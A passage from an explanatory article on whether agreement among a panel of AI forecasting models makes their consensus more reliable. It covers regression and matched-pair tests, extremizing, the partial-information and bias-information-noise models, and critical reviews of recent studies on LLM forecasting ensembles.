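As before, L(c) is the crowd's log-odds and L(m) is the average of the models' log-odds. A measures how closely the models agree on a question. It is the average standard deviation of their log-odds over all questions, minus the standard deviation on that question. A is zero when the spread is average and positive when the models agree more closely than average.

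The intercept a captures any general tendency for questions to resolve yes more or less often than the forecasts imply. The coefficient g is the weight on the crowd, and b is the weight on the consensus when the spread is ordinary. The interaction coefficient k is how much the weight on the consensus rises as the models agree more closely.

Suppose a is 0, g and b are both 0.5, and k is 0.4. The crowd's forecast is 60% and the panel's consensus is 80%. With the usual spread, the regression gives a probability of 71%. If the spread is 0.5 narrower than usual, the weight on the consensus rises to 0.7 and the probability to 76%. If the spread is 0.5 wider than usual, the weight falls to 0.3 and the probability to 65%.

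If k is zero, the spread adds no information beyond the crowd's forecast and the consensus. If k is negative, the same consensus deserves less weight when the panel agrees closely than when it is divided.

Agreement, A, has to be multiplied by L(m) because models can agree on either yes or no. Rewording "Will the bridge reopen?" as "Will the bridge stay shut?" reverses the sign of L(m) but leaves A unchanged. It still makes sense to include A as a separate term, in case questions on which models agree happen to resolve yes more often.

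The equation includes the crowd's forecast, L(c), because models probably agree more when there is plenty of news, which people read too. Without L(c), k could be positive just because everyone was well informed on the questions where the models agreed more. The crowd may also be more reliable on those questions, so a careful analyst would check whether k stays positive after adding A × L(c).

Nonlinear miscalibration in the panel can also look like an effect of agreement. For example, the models might be calibrated at 60% but underconfident at 90%, giving that forecast to events that happen 98% of the time. If they also agree more at the extremes, k will be positive even if the spread carries no information. Adding a term for the cube of L(m) allows for this nonlinearity.

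### Why independent models can pass without agreeing

A k of zero doesn't mean that the models share a bias. When the two calibrated models with separate evidence described earlier both forecast 80%, the right combined odds were 16 to 1, or about 94%. They would also have been 16 to 1 if one model had forecast 50% and the other 94%. The average log-odds are the same in both cases, so the closer agreement adds nothing, even though the models are as independent as possible.

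Closer agreement is a sign of accuracy when the spread of the forecasts depends on how good the evidence is. For example, the models may find solid reports on some questions and have to guess on others. If their forecasts all fall near 80%, they usually rest on a report, and the event happens about 80% of the time. Widely scattered forecasts that average 80% may be guesses, and the event may happen only about half the time. This pattern makes k positive. But if the models agree because they all read the same unreliable press release, as in one of the Tarrow Bridge stories, k could be negative.

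The result can also depend on how the analyst averages the forecasts. Forecasts of 60% and 95% average 77.5% as probabilities but 84% in log-odds. If 84% is right, the event is more likely than one that two models both put at 77.5%. An analyst who averaged probabilities would then find that disagreement made the consensus stronger. The analyst therefore needs to decide how far to push a consensus toward 0 or 1 before reading much into k.

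*Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) uses a similar interaction term to test which method of combining forecasts works best when experts disagree, whereas k tests whether a given consensus is more reliable when there is less disagreement. The paper analyzes the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and marks the periods in which the experts disagreed more than the median. For forecasts one quarter ahead, errors tended to be larger in those periods, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.061). The interaction term suggested that combining the forecasts with a language model held up better than the alternative when experts disagreed.

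### Comparing matched questions

A simpler test compares pairs of questions that have the same consensus and the same crowd forecast but different spreads. On the Tarrow Bridge, the models' forecasts ran from 0.88 to 0.92, and the crowd gave 0.70. Suppose the crowd also gives 0.70 to the reopening of the Orrin Tunnel, while the models give 0.70, 0.80, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.97. Averaging in log-odds gives a consensus of about 0.90 for both questions, but the standard deviation in log-odds is 0.16 for the bridge and 0.97 for the tunnel.

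With 100 such pairs, we can count how often each kind of question resolves yes. Suppose the united forecasts come true 85 times and the divided ones 75 times. Differences in the consensus or the crowd forecast can't explain this gap, because we matched the pairs on both. The standard error of the difference is almost six percentage points, so the result would be suggestive but not conclusive. For a consensus below 50%, we would count how often the questions resolve no.

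The united and divided panels being compared must have nearly the same consensus probability. If an analyst puts every consensus between 80% and 100% in one group, the united panels may average 96% and the divided ones 86%. Their success rates would then differ by ten points even if agreement added no information. Matching on time to resolution also helps, since models may converge as a deadline approaches.

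The main advantage of matching over the regression is that it makes no assumption about the shape of the panel's calibration curve. Its disadvantage is that it discards every question without a match. If the models never disagree much about events they put at 98%, no design can show how reliable a 98% forecast from a divided panel would be.

### What averaging gains from disagreement

Much of the argument for diverse panels comes from an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994. If p̄ is the average of the models' probabilities, then

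(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the panel's Brier score. The right side is the average model's Brier score minus the spread, here measured as the variance of the probabilities. The equation follows from writing each model's error as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the models. The cross term disappears because the models' deviations from their average add up to zero.

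The identity only compares the panel with its average member, so more disagreement doesn't necessarily make the panel more accurate. A change that increases the spread can also increase the average member's error by the same amount.

| Three forecasts | Outcome | Average model's Brier score | Spread | Panel's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Yes | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Yes | 0.117 | 0.027 | 0.090 |
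| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | No | 0.490 | 0 | 0.490 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | No | 0.517 | 0.027 | 0.490 |

Moving two of the forecasts apart did not change the panel's score. The spread of 0.027 is also the same whether or not the event happened, so it can't show whether the panel was right. The identity holds for any set of numbers, including random ones.

The identity does help in reading published results. *LLM-SoccerArena* attributes the small gain from averaging its seven models, 0.0047 on the Brier score, to low disagreement. By the identity, that gain equals the spread of the models' forecasts. Dividing 0.0047 by the three possible match results and taking the square root shows that the models typically differed from their average forecast by about four percentage points. Individual models scored between 0.506 and 0.546, so with such a small gain over their average score, the combined forecast probably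 scored worse than the best model.

### Does a diverse team forecast better?

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* tested whether mixing models beats repeating the best one. It used 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that resolved between May and July 2025. The candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to forecast. The paper scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with no more than three from any model. The best team had two forecasts from the trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

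The best team without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower than the best team overall on Metaculus' baseline score, which awards 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Excluding the trained model instead lowered the best team's score by 0.6 points, and excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

The paper gives no confidence intervals and treats the ranking as robust but the sizes as only indicative. Even the ranking seems uncertain. A loss of 1.7 points on each of 113 questions adds up to about 190 points. Forecasts were limited to between 5% and 95%, and the gap between those extremes on a single question is about 425 points, so a few questions on which Grok did well could account for its lead. The teams were also chosen and scored on the same questions, which favors whichever model was lucky on them.

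The paper attributes Grok's value to diversity, which it measures by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two models' forecasts. This is zero when the forecasts are equal and grows as they move apart. The measure ignores the outcome, so a model that answered at random would seem very diverse. A difference between forecasts therefore doesn't prove that Grok made different mistakes from the others, though it may well have.

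In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) set the weights for combining forecasts on one set of questions and scored the results on another. They arranged 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 groups, a weighted pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one, and in all 16 a pair came within 5% of its Brier score. Adding more models didn't consistently help.

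This is stronger evidence that weaker models can contribute useful information, and the gains generally exceeded what recalibrating a single model could achieve. But each group had about 70 weaker pairs on average, and the result requires only one of them to succeed. If the winning pair was chosen by its score on the test questions, some of the 11 successes may be luck.

Neither paper tests whether agreement on a particular question makes the consensus more reliable. Preferring a diverse panel is compatible with trusting it more when its members agree. If models rarely make the same mistakes, their agreement should be less likely to come from a shared error.

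### Agreement among models that know nothing

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting can identify correct answers without an outside check. Five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters each answered the same yes/no questions 25 times, giving 125 pooled votes per question.

They tried five ways of combining the answers: a majority vote, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by how popular each model expected its answer to be, and the "surprisingly popular" rule, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted. Suppose 80% of respondents say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but respondents predicted, on average, that 92% would. The answer "no" gets 20% of the vote instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks it. The rule works when a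 minority knows the right answer and knows that most people will get it wrong.

One of the test sets had 100 questions about events after the models' training ended. The models' individual answers were right between 49.3% and 52.6% of the time, and no voting rule did detectably better than chance. With so few questions, the confidence intervals extend about ten points either way, so a rule that raised accuracy from 50% to 57% could have gone unnoticed.

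Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure of voting to correlated errors. The models' answers were correlated, but chance-level accuracy doesn't show that this was the cause. If 125 people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing fair coins, their errors would be independent, but their majority would still be right only half the time because none of them would have any information about the answers.

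For the same reason, we can learn little about stronger forecasters from this result. It shows that models can agree without any ability to predict, so agreement alone is not evidence of skill. But the models answered these questions from memory, so the result doesn't show whether agreement is informative among models with useful evidence, such as systems that search the news. On a set of factual questions where the models had relevant knowledge, a majority vote raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but changed the other four models' accuracy by about two points or less.

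Another test set shows that a consensus can be wrong more often than right. On 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, pooled accuracy was 5.7%, and choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. But the exam's compilers had screened out questions that leading models could answer, so low accuracy is expected, and these results can't be used to estimate how often a united panel is wrong.

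### Agreement on random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when there is no correct answer by showing them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both models chose each letter equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean they gave the same answer on about 51% of the strings instead of 25%.

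The models must have responded similarly to the strings themselves. A shared preference for one letter doesn't explain their agreement, because kappa corrects for how often each model chooses each letter. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the models have similar built-in tendencies that shared factual knowledge can't explain.

Some of the agreement may arise because models tend to pick a letter they have just seen. If the characters came evenly from the 94 printable ones, about three quarters of the strings would contain at least one capital A, B, C or D, so two models with this tendency would often match. That would still be a shared habit, but it wouldn't tell us much about how models forecast elections or interest rates. The experiment shows that models can agree when there is no right answer, but it doesn't show how much of their agreement on real forecasts has the same source.

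### When unanimity is informative

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reaches a much more favorable conclusion about consensus. Liu had four models from different developers solve problems separately, then checked how often their most common answer was right. All four agreed on 85% of the problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, and those unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time.

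Liu explains the difference with a model much like Eckhardt and Lee's. Each problem has its own probability p that a model will solve it, and p varies across problems in a way that reproduces the correlation between the models' errors. When a model fails, it gives one especially tempting wrong answer with probability s. The chance that all M models give this same wrong answer is

sᴹ × average of (1 − p)ᴹ

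Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so wrong answers scatter and unanimity is a good sign that the answer is right. Given measured values for accuracy, error correlation and the distribution of wrong answers, the model predicted consensus accuracy on seven test sets with an average error of about three percentage points. It did just as well when the distribution of wrong answers came from the other six sets.

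Yes/no forecasting lacks this protection. There is only one wrong answer, so s is 1. Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time:

| Type of question | Error correlation | All four right | All four give the same wrong answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0 | 41.0% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Many possible answers, s = 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.8% | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| Yes/no | 0.5 | 63.8% | 7.0% | 90.1% |

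An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic, since Liu measured 0.47 between models from different families and 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. At that correlation, unanimous answers are wrong about 14 times as often on the yes/no questions as on those with many answers. They are still more accurate than a single model, which is right 80% of the time. But a forecasting panel also gives probabilities, which may already reflect the extra confidence that agreement would justify. Liu's models gave only answers, so the study couldn't test whether agreement adds anything to a stated probability.

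The panel's low accuracy on GPQA also needs explaining. Its consensus was right on just 36.9% of the four-option questions, even though the panel included Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), the same model's most common answer was right on 63% of 48 GPQA questions. A problem with the prompts or with reading the answers could have lowered the GPQA accuracy that Liu measured, and perhaps also distorted the estimate of shared errors.

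### Repeated answers and shared mistakes

Ding's audit looks mainly at how often a model agrees with itself. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models to GPQA questions and competition mathematics problems, asking each question 50 times. Ding then compared how often the most common answer appeared with whether it was correct.

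Higher agreement was associated with higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, had one of the weakest correlations. At least 80% of its answers matched on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it kept the same answer across orders on only 35% of the questions. The drop in accuracy is uncertain with so few questions, but the instability is large. Wording can affect forecasters in a similar way. A researcher can check for this by asking both whether a bridge will reopen and whether it will stay shut, then seeing whether the two probabilities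 add up to 100%.

In a separate check with Anthropic's Claude models, Ding found that models from different companies also shared mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both failed (67%), compared with about 31% expected given each model's preference for certain answer letters. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were similar. For Claude Opus 4.7, the match rate was 50% against an expected 27%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

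Ding notes that some of the questions may have had wrong answer keys, so some of the shared "mistakes" may have been correct answers. The comparison also doesn't correct for chance agreement while holding question difficulty fixed, and models may agree on a wrong option because it would tempt any solver. Even with these limits, the audit gives good reason not to treat repeated answers, or even matching answers from two companies' models, as a reliable measure of confidence. It doesn't show how agreement behaves in forecasting, where a model can express doubt by giving a probability such as 60%.

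### Consistency across different questions

Agreement can also mean that one forecaster's answers to different questions make sense together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an AI agent that puts an 8% chance on Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance on it invading Austria. Both forecasts can be mathematically correct, but together they imply that if Russia invades another European country, it will very likely invade Austria.

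FutureSearch had a model look for such oddities in the forecasts of nine agents on 1,430 yes/no questions and revise the forecasts to remove them. It rated an agent as more consistent if its forecasts needed smaller changes. The most consistent agent, whose forecasts changed by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, was also the most accurate, and the least consistent, at 2.04 points, was the least accurate. Across the nine agents, consistency and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85.

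Nine agents are too few to establish a general rule, and better models could be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. The effect of the revisions is more informative because it compares each agent with itself. Brier scores improved for all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. FutureSearch sells forecasting based on this kind of system, so an outside replication would be valuable.

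This result concerns one agent's forecasts on many questions, whereas a panel's agreement concerns many models' forecasts on one question. FutureSearch argues that producing a coherent but false picture of the world takes effort, because every forecast has to look reasonable while all of them err in a coordinated way. But a shared habit could produce such a picture without effort. For example, models that all assume official deadlines will be met will give consistent forecasts across a hundred public works projects and agree with one another on every project.

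## Telling shared evidence from shared error

When two models both give an event a 70% chance, the right conclusion depends on how they reached that number. Suppose even odds were reasonable before either model saw any evidence. If each model found its own evidence, the event should happen about 84% of the time. If both read the same report, it should happen 70% of the time. If both forecasts came from a shared habit unrelated to the outcome, such as reacting to an official's confident tone, the event may happen only half the time.

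The 84% comes from counting. Suppose 100 of 200 questions resolve yes, and each model is calibrated and gives 0.7 to half of the questions and 0.3 to the rest. Each model then gives 0.7 to 70 of the yeses and 30 of the nos. If the second model's evidence is independent of the first's among questions with the same outcome, it also gives 0.7 to 70% of those 70 yeses and 30% of those 30 nos. Both models therefore give 0.7 to 49 questions that resolve yes and 9 that resolve no, so yes is the outcome for 49/58 ≈ 84% of them. Equivalently, each 0.7 forecast multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3, so two of them turn even odds into 49 to 9.

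On 100 unrelated questions where both models give 0.7, we would therefore expect about 84, 70 or 50 yeses, and chance would typically move the count by four or five. But a count near 70 doesn't prove that the models used the same evidence. Each could have separate, weak evidence that justifies only 0.6 or 0.4 and exaggerate it to 0.7 or 0.3. The event would then happen 69% of the time when both give 0.7. We could detect the exaggeration by checking each model separately, because the event would happen only 60% of the time when that model gives 0.7.

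| Source of the forecasts | Yes when one model gives 0.7 | Yes when both give 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 70% | 84% |
| Same evidence | 70% | 70% |
| Shared habit, no evidence | 50% | 50% |
| Separate weak evidence, exaggerated | 60% | 69% |

### Extremizing

Averaging the two forecasts gives 70% in every row of the table. Extremizing pushes the average further from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor α. The right α is 2 for separate evidence, 1 for the same evidence and 0 for the shared habit. An analyst can estimate α with a logistic regression of resolved outcomes on the panel's average log-odds.

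According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), extremizing has improved combined forecasts in practice, and the right amount is larger when the forecasters' information overlaps less. But an estimated extremizing factor above 1 doesn't prove that a panel has separate evidence. A single model that hedges toward 50% also needs a factor above 1, and a panel of copies of one model, such as the AIA Forecaster's, can need one too.

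It helps to estimate the factor both for a single model and for the panel's average. In the example with exaggerated evidence, the factor is 0.48 for one model and 0.96 for the average of two. It also doubles for two calibrated models with separate evidence. If both models repeated the same reading of the same report, the two factors would be equal. But the factor can also rise when two models read the same report and each adds its own random error, because averaging reduces that error. A rise therefore shows that the second model adds something, but not necessarily new evidence.

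Extremizing away from 50% can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 30% forecast there means rain is more likely than usual. If two models with separate evidence both give 30%, each has raised the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.9. Together they justify odds of about 1.65, or a 62% chance. Doubling the log-odds around 50% would lower the forecast to 16%. An analyst therefore has to estimate both the starting probability and the amount of extremizing, and *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) points out that this requires several related questions.

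Doubling the log-odds can be too much even when forecasters have separate evidence and start from even odds. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is two-headed. Each sees a flip come up heads and correctly answers 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, which is what doubling the log-odds gives.

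*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also gives an example in which two experts forecast tomorrow's flip of a coin. The coin's chance of heads is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each expert has seen one earlier flip come up heads and again answers 2/3. If they saw different flips, the combined forecast should be 3/4, which requires a factor of about 1.6. Even different flips aren't independent given tomorrow's result, because both depend on the coin's unknown chance of heads. Many real questions probably resemble this one more than the basket, since chance can still affect the outcome after all the evidence is in.

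### Measuring overlap in evidence

The forecasts alone can't show which coin story is true. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar therefore proposed the partial information framework, which describes how much forecasters' evidence overlaps. It assumes that all forecasters start from the same prior probability, use some part of the available information and report the correct probability given that part. Every forecaster is therefore calibrated, and forecasts differ only because they use different information.

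Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, show what this implies for the variances and covariances of forecasts. For each calibrated forecaster,

Cov(p, y) = Var(p)

When a calibrated forecaster puts questions at 70%, their average outcome is 0.7. Outcomes therefore rise one for one with forecasts on average, so the covariance of forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecasts. A calibrated forecaster who uses more information makes more variable forecasts, so higher variance is a good sign. The covariance between two such forecasters' forecasts measures how much their information overlaps. If one forecaster knows everything the other knows, this covariance equals the variance of the less informed forecaster's forecasts.

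The forecasts of the models that answer 0.7 or 0.3 have a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. If the models read the same evidence, the covariance between their forecasts is also 0.04. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the covariance is 0.0064, which is above zero because both forecasts are still correlated with the outcome.

This interpretation fails when the models share a habit instead of evidence. If an official's tone moves both models between 0.3 and 0.7 but has no connection to the outcome, their variances and the covariance between them are all 0.04, as with shared evidence. Only each model's covariance with the outcome differs, at zero instead of 0.04. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues designed their method for forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown, so it has to assume that the forecasts are calibrated and would count the habit as shared information.

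The 2014 paper uses a more specific version for calculations. An event happens if the sum of many small pieces of evidence, some positive and some negative, is above zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. Suppose two models each see a fifth of the pieces and both give 70%. The best combined forecast is 70% if they saw the same pieces, about 77% if half of each model's pieces are common to both, and about 89% if they saw entirely different ones.

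The last number is higher than 84% because the pieces add up to the outcome, as if one model had some of the votes from the north of a country and the other had some from the south. The formula for the typical extremizing factor contains N/(1 + (N − 1)λ), which also gives a panel's effective number of forecasters, but here λ is the share of each forecaster's evidence that another forecaster also uses.

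Satopää, Jensen and colleagues applied the framework to geopolitical forecasts and to 416 students' guesses of 20 people's weights from photographs. In both cases, it combined the forecasts noticeably better than standard methods that treat differences between forecasters as measurement error. This suggests that people use different information, but it doesn't test whether AI models do.

### Separating bias, information and noise

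The bias-information-noise (BIN) model drops the assumption that forecasters are calibrated and uses resolved outcomes to measure their errors. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with the question of whether two fair coin tosses will both be heads. A forecaster who learns the first result answers 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. The variance of these forecasts and their covariance with the outcome are both 0.0625, so all their variation is information.

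Another forecaster learns the results of two tosses but doesn't realize that one came from an unrelated coin. They answer 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. The forecast's variance is now 0.1875, but its covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, so the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

For real questions, the BIN model uses two latent (unobserved) variables. Z* represents everything that will determine the outcome, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. Z represents a forecaster's reading of the evidence. Both follow normal distributions, and Z* has a variance of 1.

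| Parameter | Definition | What a larger value means |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, μ | Mean of Z minus mean of Z* | The forecasts lean further toward yes |
| Information, γ | Covariance of Z and Z* | The forecasts follow the outcome more closely |
| Noise, δ | Variance of Z minus γ | The forecasts move more for reasons unrelated to the outcome |

The forecaster turns Z into a probability using

p = Φ(Z/√(1 − γ))

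where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The square root reflects how much uncertainty remains after the forecaster has used the available information.

In this model, "bias" means only an average lean toward yes or no. Suppose a panel trusts official deadlines too much, and half the questions concern deadlines. This habit raises the panel's average forecast, which counts as bias. It also raises the forecasts on deadline questions relative to the others for no good reason, which counts as noise. A shared bias in the sense of a misleading shared departure can therefore appear mostly as noise.

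An analyst can check whether that noise is shared by comparing γ with the covariance between two forecasters' Z values, which the model also estimates. If information and noise are unrelated, shared information can contribute at most γ to this covariance. Suppose γ is 0.2 and δ is 0.3 for both forecasters, and their covariance is 0.4. At least 0.2 of that covariance must come from shared noise, which is two thirds of each forecaster's noise. A covariance below 0.2 would be harder to interpret, because it could come from overlapping evidence, shared noise or both.

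### The assumptions behind the BIN model

The model assumes that the latent variables follow bell curves and that forecasters within a group have the same expected bias, information and noise. It also assumes that different questions are independent and share one base rate. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that broke some of these assumptions, and it still recovered the true parameters fairly well. With people's geopolitical forecasts, the average correlation between forecasts on different events was only 0.12. It could be higher for AI models that approach hundreds of similar questions in the same way. A panel of models from different developers may also break the assumption of equal parameters.

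The most important assumption is that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew about the noise would hedge, and the hedged forecasts would look like those of a less informed forecaster with no noise. For example, with γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.4, fully hedged forecasts are indistinguishable from noise-free ones with γ = 0.2.

A forecaster can also seem to gain information by exaggerating. Suppose half of all questions resolve yes and a forecaster has information γ = 0.20 and no noise or bias. Doubling the Φ⁻¹ value of every forecast turns a typical 69% into 84% and a typical 31% into 16%. The forecasts stay in the same order, and the forecaster has learned nothing. But in the model's equations, the overconfidence appears as a mixture of extra information, which rises from 0.20 to 0.36, and extra noise, which rises from 0 to 0.28.

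Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the model to study a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters all improved accuracy, and the largest part of each improvement came from reducing noise. Even training designed to reduce bias worked mainly this way. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Averaging therefore does little for a panel whose members share the same noise.

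### The BIN model on trained AI forecasters

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, applied the BIN model to AI forecasters. They trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved news questions, separately with each of five scoring rules that all reward honest probabilities but penalize errors differently. They then tested each version five times on 965 other questions and used the BIN model to explain its improvement over the original model.

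| Training rule | From less bias | From less noise | From more information | Total implied by the BIN model | Observed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Brier score | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% | 5.8% | 7.0% |

The percentages are reductions in the untrained model's Brier score, which was 0.186. The Beta(8,8) rule puts the most weight on errors near 50%, and its negative value means that noise got worse. For the five rules, the improvement implied by the BIN model is 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points smaller than the observed improvement. They differ because the BIN model estimates expected scores from its bell curves instead of splitting up the actual scores. The difference is small compared with the total improvement, but larger than the estimated noise contribution for three of the five rules.

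The comparison between the log and Brier versions seems more reliable at first. The Brier version had more information, the log version had less noise, and this pattern persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated both trainings three times with different random seeds. The BIN model assigned each difference a probability above 99.9%.

But in those repetitions, both versions were equally good at telling yeses from nos. If we pick one question that resolved yes and one that resolved no, each version gave the yes a higher forecast about 74% of the time. The Brier version was less well calibrated and seemed to have both more information and more noise, but more extreme forecasts alone could produce that mix, as in the doubling example. The assumption that forecasters don't correct for their own noise is less plausible for these models than for untrained people, because training on outcomes could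 itself teach a model to hedge or exaggerate.

This study compares versions of one model, so it doesn't show how much error models from different developers share. An analyst could find out by fitting the BIN model to a mixed panel and reporting the covariance between the models alongside γ.

### Changing the models and the evidence

The within-outcome correlation and the interaction test are observational, so neither can identify what caused an agreement. An experiment can do so by changing the suspected cause. In the Tarrow Bridge example, all five models relied on a ministry press release. A researcher could hide such releases from the models on a random half of similar questions. Suppose the panel's average forecast is 0.75 without the releases and 0.90 with them. If 90% of the projects finish on time, the releases were valid evidence. If 75% do, the releases pushed the panel's forecasts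 too high.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament and varied which models were in each group of three and what evidence they received. A group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 or three copies of one of these models. Gemini Pro 2.5 also summarized human forecasters' comments into three pieces of information. In some groups every member received all three pieces, and in others each member received a different one.

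The members forecast separately, then read each other's forecasts and reasoning and revised their own. Schneider and Schramm scored the group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69.

| Group | Evidence | Log loss before discussion | After discussion | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
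| Different models | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Same model | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Same model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, and groups of copies didn't improve. Only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it might not remain so after correcting for testing four groups. Comparing the two kinds of group is more informative than testing each alone. With shared evidence, their changes differ by 0.040, which is roughly 2.5 standard errors based on the published figures, if we treat the groups as independent. This is fairly good evidence that different models can correct each other in ways that copies can't.

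The result also fits the idea that copies of a model repeat the same mistakes, since these groups had the same evidence and differed only in their models. But Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy, and comparing the correlations between members' forecasts would be a more direct test. If the within-outcome correlation fell when the models differed, shared habits would be a likely cause, whereas a fall when the evidence differed would mean the models had been relying on shared evidence.

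The experiment reveals little about evidence because the information hardly improved the forecasts. Giving different models all three pieces lowered log loss by 0.038 compared with giving them none (p = 0.33), and doing the same for copies made almost no difference. Spreading unhelpful information around a group can't show whether the group can pool its members' information. The summaries may have left out the useful details, or the models may have already had them.

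### Asking the question both ways

Some shared biases depend on a question's wording, and these are easier to test. A model biased toward yes will give too high a probability both to "Will the bridge reopen by 30 June?" and to "Will the bridge stay shut through 30 June?". If it gives 0.65 and 0.55, the two probabilities add up to 1.20 instead of 1, so they are too high by an average of 10 percentage points. Averaging 0.65 with 0.45 (1 minus 0.55) gives a forecast of 0.55 for reopening.

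Random noise makes some sums too high and others too low, so the average sum over many questions should be close to 1 if noise is the only problem. An average clearly above 1 for every model in a panel indicates a shared bias toward yes. The test doesn't require outcomes, but outcomes can show whether correcting for this bias makes the panel's forecasts more accurate.

This also separates a tendency to say yes from a tendency to expect too much change. Most questions are about whether something new will happen, so both tendencies raise the probability forecast for yes.

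| Habit | "Will it reopen?" | "Will it stay shut?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes too readily | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Expects too much change | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A model that expects too much change passes the test, and its error can be found only by comparing its forecasts with outcomes. People also expect too much change. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues coded every question in the intelligence tournament so that yes meant a change from the status quo, and untrained individuals had a clear bias toward yes.

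Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, included negated pairs among ten tests of logical consistency. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. For forecasts p and q on a question and its negation, the violation is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when the two forecasts, p and q, add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and the study counted any value of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of pairs generated from news articles. By a second measure, it failed on 61% and 56%.

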